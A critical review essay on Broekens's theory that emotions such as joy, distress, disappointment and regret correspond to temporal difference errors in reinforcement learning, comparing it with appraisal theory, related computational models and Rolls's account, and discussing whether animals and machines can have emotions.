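Suppose the ticket has three digits, each with a one in ten chance of being right, and the prize is 1,000. Without discounting, the ticket is worth 1 before the draw. Its value rises to 10 after one correct digit and 100 after two, giving temporal difference errors of 9 and 90. If the last digit is wrong, the value drops to 0 and the error is −100. Someone whose first digit is wrong also wins nothing, but has an error of only −1.

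Broekens suggests that, by the same mechanism, people who convince themselves they will fail an exam feel part of the distress early, so the failure itself hurts slightly less. He considers this a healthy function of anticipation, which spreads a large TD error over time.

An animal that could not remember what it had anticipated would have the same temporal difference error when the last digit came up wrong, but Broekens thinks it would feel only distress. On his account, the memory of having expected more distinguishes disappointment from distress.

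Jacobs raised a problem with measuring such feelings by the difference between outcome and expectation. The TD error is the same for someone who expects 10 and gets 1 as for someone who expects 10,000 and gets 9,991, but the first person would surely be more disappointed. Jacobs therefore divided the outcome by the expectation instead. A defender of TDRL theory could answer that money matters less to people the more of it they have, but would then need a separate account of how money becomes reward.

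### Regret

Regret requires a comparison with something the person could have done instead. Broekens and Dai have the agent revise its action values after a disappointing outcome, look back over the actions it took, and calculate for each one

Regret(a) = max_b Q_new(s,b) − Q_new(s,a)

Here a is the action taken in state s, and the first term is the revised value of the best action available there. If a is still the best action, regret is 0. An earlier model by Stephen Marsh and Pamela Briggs defined regret as how far the actual outcome fell short of the expected one. Broekens and Dai reject this definition because people can be disappointed by a choice they would make again.

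The researchers tested the formula in a maze with a reward of 20 at the end of the left arm and 30 at the end of the right. Over 39 episodes, the agent learned to go right. They then changed the right-hand reward to 29, 10 or −30 and let the agent walk there once more. Without discounting, its disappointment on arrival and regret at the junction should be as follows.

| New reward on the right | TD error on arrival | Regret about turning right |
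|---|---|---|
| 29 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 | 10 |
| −30 | −60 | 50 |

Where the agent's regret occurred depended on how it revised its values. Broekens and Dai compared three methods, each working backwards along the path. When the reward dropped to 29, none of them produced regret, because going right was still best.

With the larger changes, a method based on SARSA spread regret over the whole path, with the most near the end. It revised each action using the value of the next action the agent had actually taken, so the drop in value reached all the earlier steps. A method based on Q-learning placed regret only on the last step. It revised each action using the best action available in the next state, and the alternatives at the last step still had their old values, so the drop did not reach earlier steps.

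The remaining method, Monte Carlo re-evaluation, simulated many episodes from every state on the path, trying each available action and averaging the total reward. Only this method placed regret mainly at the junction. When the reward became −30, the agent also regretted its later steps along the right arm, because it could still have turned back.

Broekens and Dai call this "important evidence" that regret is a form of TD error assessment. But they tried three methods and chose the one whose result matched their idea of human regret. TDRL theory did not specify in advance which method to use. If the SARSA method had placed regret at the junction, they could have claimed the same support for the theory. The experiment therefore shows that a model of regret can be built from revised action values, but not that the theory predicts regret.

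A study they cite, by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues, gives some independent support for their method. People who recalled a regret tended to imagine acting differently, while people who recalled a disappointment tended to imagine different circumstances. Monte Carlo re-evaluation likewise tries out other actions. However, defining regret as a comparison with rejected alternatives already implies that the agent must evaluate those alternatives. Researchers could test the theory by keeping the Monte Carlo method fixed, using it to predict how strongly people will regret each step in new tasks, and comparing the predictions with people's reports.

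Missed opportunities would be a useful case to include. Suppose the right arm still pays 30, as expected, but the agent learns that the left arm now pays 50. The action it took has no TD error, yet the formula gives a regret of 20. People regret not buying shares that later rose sharply, so the formula may well be right. But Broekens and Dai describe regret as a negative TD error that pushes the chosen action's value below that of an alternative, and here the chosen action's value has not changed. To count this regret as a TD error, they would have to include increases in the value of an action the agent never took.

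## Responses from appraisal theory and reinforcement learning

TDRL theory has drawn few direct responses. No appraisal theorist has published a critique of it. Hernández-Marcos and Ros (2024), in *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, mention it only in a list of research on artificial emotion that they call "predominantly theoretical". Most work relevant to the theory comes from Broekens and his co-authors, or from researchers working independently on similar questions.

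### Matching appraisals to learning signals

Broekens presents his theory as compatible with appraisal theory. To show this, he matches the evaluations in three psychological models to quantities in a learning agent. The first is Reisenzein's belief-desire theory. The second is Klaus Scherer's component process model, which breaks appraisal into a series of checks on an event. The third, by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, derives 22 emotions from evaluations of events, objects and people's actions.

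| Evaluation | Model | Counterpart in a learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| How desirable a state is | Reisenzein | TD error |
| How likely the state is | Reisenzein | Probability in the agent's model of the world, or 1 for the present state |
| Whether an event is sudden, novel or pleasant in itself | Scherer | Change of state and strength of the reward |
| Whether an event helps one's goals | Scherer | TD error |
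| Who was responsible, and whether an act broke a norm | Scherer; Ortony, Clore and Collins | None |

Jacobs's thesis works out the matches for the last two models in more detail, and Broekens allows that some of them may prove wrong.

The match between desire and the TD error is doubtful. Someone who wants a job worth 10 wants it just as much after a promising interview as before. But if the interview raises the chance of an offer from 10 to 90 per cent, the TD error from an offer falls from 9 to 1. Moerland and colleagues calculate hope as probability times TD error, so hope would be 0.9 both before the interview (0.1 × 9) and after it (0.9 × 1). If hope were instead probability times the full desire of 10, it would rise from 1 to 9, which seems closer to what a candidate would feel.

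Broekens's theory has a large gap in its treatment of agency and norms. One of the three kinds of evaluation in the model of Ortony, Clore and Collins concerns people's actions, and Scherer's model includes checks on whether an event fits a person's self-image and society's norms. The TD error also has no counterpart to surprise without valence, although a learning agent can register such surprise by how rarely the event occurs according to its model of the world.

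### Anger and guilt

Broekens explains some social emotions as messages about TD errors. An angry person signals to an offender that the offender's action has made things worse. The signal works like a punishment, making the offender less inclined to repeat the action. Guilt is the offender's own feedback about this change in motivation, and showing guilt lets the angry person know that the message has arrived. The exchange can prevent a fight between them. Broekens would say that dogs feel anger and guilt but frogs do not, because a species that does not live socially does not need to work out who is responsible for what.

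This is a plausible account of why people show anger, but it does less to explain what makes the feeling anger rather than distress. Suppose a train passenger is bruised twice, once when a stranger stumbles and once when a stranger stamps on purpose. If both bruises are equally painful and unexpected, the TD errors are the same, but the passenger will probably be angry only about the second. A defender could reply that the deliberate act is a sign of more harm to come, so its error is larger. But a larger error should only mean more distress, and people can stay angry with a stranger who has already left the train.

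Ortony, Clore and Collins treat anger as displeasure at an event combined with disapproval of someone's action. The TD error can account for the displeasure, but Broekens accepts that it cannot account for the disapproval by itself, because standard reinforcement learning cannot attribute an event to another agent. He suggests learning among several agents as a starting point.

Guilt is also difficult for the theory to explain. A thief who steals money worth a reward of 10 from a friend, without being suspected, has a positive TD error. The theory can account for guilt only if the friend's loss counts as a negative reward for the thief. If it counts as −4, the total error is still 6, which is joy under the theory. But the thief may be pleased about the money and also feel guilty, and a single number cannot represent both feelings.

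The order in which emotions develop also fits the theory poorly. Broekens reports that anger appears at around four to six months, before fear. Yet he holds that anger requires a concept of self and other, and that a baby cannot be angry with its caregivers because it cannot detect responsibility. If anger requires this much understanding, it is odd that it appears before fear, which requires only looking ahead. He could class the early outbursts as distress or rage, but he would then need a way, independent of his theory, to tell them from anger.

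### Models that add further appraisals

Broekens helped build a model that combines the TD error with other appraisals. *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) illustrates it with two office workers whose computers fail during an important task. Frank, a trainee, does not know what to do and feels desperate. David, an expert, can fix the fault but is angry about the lost time. The model calculates four of Scherer's 14 checks and uses Δ for the TD error multiplied by the learning rate.

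| Appraisal | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Suddenness | 1 minus the share of past occasions on which the same action in the same state led to this result |
| Goal relevance | Size of Δ, ignoring its sign |
| Conduciveness | 0.5 + 0.5Δ, with Δ limited to between −1 and 1 |
| Power | Average value of the actions available in the new state, minus the lowest value |

A classifier then turns the four numbers into intensities of emotions such as joy, boredom and irritation, using links between appraisals and emotions that Scherer and his colleagues reported. Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues (2024) evaluated the model against people's responses to short descriptions of situations in a series of vignette studies. They presented the combined approach in *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

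The model's design implies that the TD error alone is not enough to tell emotions apart. Frank and David get the same bad news, and the model distinguishes desperation from anger by how much power each has. Agreement with human ratings could not show that the TD error is enough, because the predictions depend on all four appraisals and on a classifier built from appraisal research. To show that, researchers would have to remove suddenness and power and find that the predictions got no worse.

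The model does support the weaker claim that the TD error could determine how good or bad an emotion feels and how strong it is, while other learning quantities determine which emotion it is. It calculates power from action values and suddenness from a world model, both of which a reinforcement-learning agent may already have. Broekens wrote in 2018 that valence alone cannot describe every emotion, so he could accept this claim.

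Two of the formulas are open to question. Relevance and conduciveness both come from Δ, so an event that changes no expectations has no relevance. A salary that arrives exactly as expected would count as irrelevant to someone who needs it for the rent. The formula for power gives more weight to avoiding disaster than to achieving success. If one person has four actions worth 10 and a fifth worth −90, the average is −10 and power is 80. If another has one action worth 10 and four worth 0, power is only 2, although the second person has a better chance of improving things by choosing well.

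Broekens developed a more recent model, which moves further from the TD error, with Agnes Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven who has also written on appraisal theory with Scherer. In *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), including Broekens, criticise models driven by prediction errors for often labelling numerical signals as feelings "in ways that lack psychological grounding". This is the closest an appraisal theorist has come to criticising the approach in print.

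In the goal-directed theory, affect (the positive or negative side of experience) has two sources. A person feels bad in proportion to the distance from a goal and the goal's importance, and feels good on reaching it. A promising action adds positive affect, equal in this model to the chance of success times the importance of the goal. The researchers simulated an agent whose goal is to roll a six. With an importance of 1 and a distance of 5, the agent's affect starts at −5. When the agent learns that it can throw a die, its affect rises to −5 + 1/6, or about −4.83. Rolling a six gives it an affect of 1, and in the simplest version any other number returns it to −5.

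For a TD learner, if a six is worth 1 and any other number nothing, the chance to throw is worth 1/6. Rolling a six then gives a prediction error of 5/6, and missing gives −1/6. After a miss, the learner's distress ends once it has adjusted its expectations, whereas the goal-directed agent feels bad for as long as it falls short of its goal. Success that is certain in advance brings no joy in TDRL theory but full positive affect in the goal-directed theory. The goal-directed theory still uses prediction errors, but to update what the agent expects from its actions.

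Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues have so far tested their model only in simulation, but they intend to compare it with human data. That comparison could usefully include cases where people are certain to succeed. If their joy at reaching a goal does not fade as success becomes routine, the result would favor the goal-directed account.

### Happiness as the TD error

Three years before Broekens published the full theory, Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed almost the same equation in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They define an agent's happiness as its TD error and identify pleasure with reward. They note that their definition matches the formula for joy that Jacobs and colleagues had published, apart from the factor 1 − P. They reject that factor because it uses the true probability of an event, which the agent may not know. This objection does not apply to Jacobs's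 simulations, where P came from the agent's own model of the world.

Daswani and Leike wanted a definition of happiness that would not depend on the scale of the rewards, would use only information the agent has, would allow comparisons between agents, and would agree with data on human happiness.

They use the condition on scale to argue against equating happiness with reward. If happiness were reward, adding 100 to every reward would make an agent look much happier, even though the same actions would still be best and nothing in its task would have changed. The TD error avoids this problem because the added amount cancels out once the agent has learned the new values. Multiplying every reward by 3 triples the errors but doesn't change their signs. Only the sign of an agent's happiness is therefore meaningful, so the definition does not fully allow comparisons between agents.

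The definition meets the condition on information, but a test on human data was inconclusive. Daswani and Leike applied their measure to the smartphone gambling study by Rutledge and colleagues. Its average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model based on total reward. The gambles had an expected reward close to zero, so prediction errors and rewards were too similar to tell apart.

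Their main mathematical result is that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. A state's true value is the average of the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next state, so the differences from it average to zero. For example, if a reward of 10 comes half the time, the agent expects 5, and the errors of 5 and −5 cancel out. Such an agent can still be lucky or unlucky on any one occasion. An agent that underestimates the rewards in its world can be happy on average until it corrects its estimates.

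Daswani and Leike connect this to the finding that people tend to return to a baseline after good or bad events, but admit that it does not explain why baselines differ. Their definition of happiness also has the uncomfortable consequence that an agent in constant, fully predicted pain would have a happiness of zero. Daswani and Leike can say that the agent lacks pleasure, and Broekens can say that its mood is low, but the TD error does not reflect its misery on either account.

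Daswani and Leike also show that an agent that knows the best possible values but sometimes takes worse actions will be unhappy on average. This result depends on the difference between state values and action values, which Broekens says does not matter for his discussion. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the agent takes one that it knows is worth 6. Daswani and Leike compare the outcome with the value of the state, which is 10, so the average error is −4 and the choice causes distress. Broekens's formula compares the outcome with the value of the action taken, which is 6, so the average error is 0 and the choice causes no distress on average.

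### Patterns over time and kinds of reward

Hernández-Marcos and Ros doubt that the TD error alone is the right signal. They propose that emotions correspond to patterns over time in quantities that matter to an agent, such as recent and expected rewards. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, then collected 20,220 sequences of 20 steps each. They also recorded the TD error, but used only the reward and the value of the state in their analysis. One program compressed each sequence to five numbers, and another sorted the results into eight groups. They named the groups after emotions by comparing them with a table of idealised patterns. For example, they classed ordinary rewards with rising expectations as excitement.

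To test the names, they showed 96 people short clips of the landings and asked them to rate the pilot's likely feelings for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The ratings differed significantly between every pair of emotions except optimism and high optimism. This shows that viewers saw emotional differences between the situations, but it is weaker evidence for the particular names, which the researchers had chosen beforehand.

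The order of the ratings fits TDRL theory poorly. Viewers gave the highest pleasure ratings to satisfaction, in which the agent receives a large reward and its expectations fall back to average. If the agent had expected that reward, the reward and the fall in expectations cancel out, leaving a TD error near zero. Viewers rated excitement, in which rising expectations produce positive TD errors, below satisfaction and both kinds of optimism. They seem to have judged how well the landing was going more than how much it had just improved. However, they were rating an imaginary pilot, and they disagreed most about excitement.

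The experiment did not reproduce habituation, which TDRL theory explains well. Hernández-Marcos and Ros attribute this to the short episodes and suggest adding longer-term averages. *Affective Reinforcement Learning*, by Barthet and colleagues (2026), surveys the wider field. Hilpert and colleagues cite it in their work on Insight.

Edmund Rolls, whose earlier work Broekens extends, offers a more direct contrast. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines emotions as states that arise when rewards or punishers arrive, stop or fail to arrive. He estimates that there are about 100 basic kinds of rewards and punishers, including sweet tastes, pleasant touch and pain, and holds that each produces its own kind of feeling. On this view, missing out on ice cream feels emotionally different from missing out on a caress. Broekens would attribute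 the difference to the sensations involved and say that the distress is the same. To that extent, they disagree about how much of an experience to call emotion.

Rolls's theory and the TD theory differ more on bad outcomes. The TD error is −10 whether an expected reward of 10 fails to arrive or an unexpected punishment of −10 occurs. Rolls separates the two events, linking the missing reward to frustration, anger or sadness and the punishment to fear. He cites neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques that respond when an expected reward does not come but not to a cue for unpleasant salt water, and other neurons that respond to expected punishers. The brain evidently represents these events separately at this stage, though it could still combine them elsewhere. Rolls also holds that a missing reward causes anger if the person can do something about it and sadness if not, which is close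 to the role of power in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

Rolls also places the dopamine error signal outside the main system for emotion. He thinks it trains habits, and that habitual behaviour involves little feeling. Researchers can tell a habit from a goal-directed action by feeding an animal until it no longer wants the food. An animal that was acting for the food stops at once, while one that was acting from habit carries on. A SARSA agent whose states did not register hunger would also carry on, until experience lowered the value of the action. Broekens thinks this kind of learning is enough for joy and distress, whereas Rolls ties emotion to goal-directed actions. Both expect well-practised routines to involve little emotion. They differ over an animal that is certain of its reward but has not yet formed a habit. Its TD error is zero, but Rolls would still expect the reward to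 produce an emotion.

### Animals and machines

Broekens attributes emotion only to animals that can learn from delayed consequences. He argues that a naturally evolved species can do this only if it assesses TD errors, and that assessing them is enough for a rudimentary form of joy and distress. He takes play, parenting and the settling of social conflicts as signs of such assessment. He therefore counts many animals as emotional, including rats, dogs and ravens, but doubts that flies, spiders or zebrafish feel anything in the human sense.

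Delayed learning doesn't establish that an animal uses TD errors, because it could wait until a whole sequence of actions was over and credit every step with the total reward, as Monte Carlo methods do. Broekens also states the test more strictly, as behaviour that "can only be explained with TD error processing", but observation alone will rarely exclude every other explanation. The test may also include animals he wants to exclude. Hernández-Marcos and Ros note that arthropods have a counterpart to dopamine, called octopamine. If flies learn from TD errors, Broekens would have to count them as candidates for emotion.

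He does not treat machines the same way. A program that learns from TD errors, he says, simulates emotion without having it, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. But the program actually computes TD errors and changes its behaviour as a result, much as a calculator really adds. If an emotion is a TD error, then the program has emotions. The comparison with rain assumes that emotion requires something more, but does not show what is missing.

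Broekens's other reason is that rewards in animals come from a body that can be hungry, hurt or ill, so the numbers refer to "something real and felt". This makes his position consistent, because he claims that TD learning is sufficient only in evolved species, and all of them have such bodies. But whether a signal is felt then depends on the body, and he needs to say which feature of the body matters. If it is having needs, a robot has them too, because it can run out of power. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotions, describes emotion-like behaviour in robots whose falling energy threatens their task. If it is living tissue, Broekens needs to explain why. Bodies also regulate blood pressure without any noticeable feeling, so serving a bodily need cannot be enough to make a signal felt.

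The evidence he cites from the biologist Marc Bekoff gives him better grounds for treating a dog and a program differently. Other animals have brains and behaviour similar to those of humans, respond similarly to many drugs, and share evolutionary origins with humans. These similarities would count in the dog's favour even if the program computed exactly the same errors. However, this evidence does not depend on TDRL theory, and it is weaker for species less like humans, for which a criterion based on learning would be most useful.

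Daswani and Leike avoid the problem by defining happiness without reference to consciousness, though they add that consciousness might determine whose happiness deserves concern. Broekens leaves himself room to change his mind, writing that machines cannot experience anything "at least at this point".
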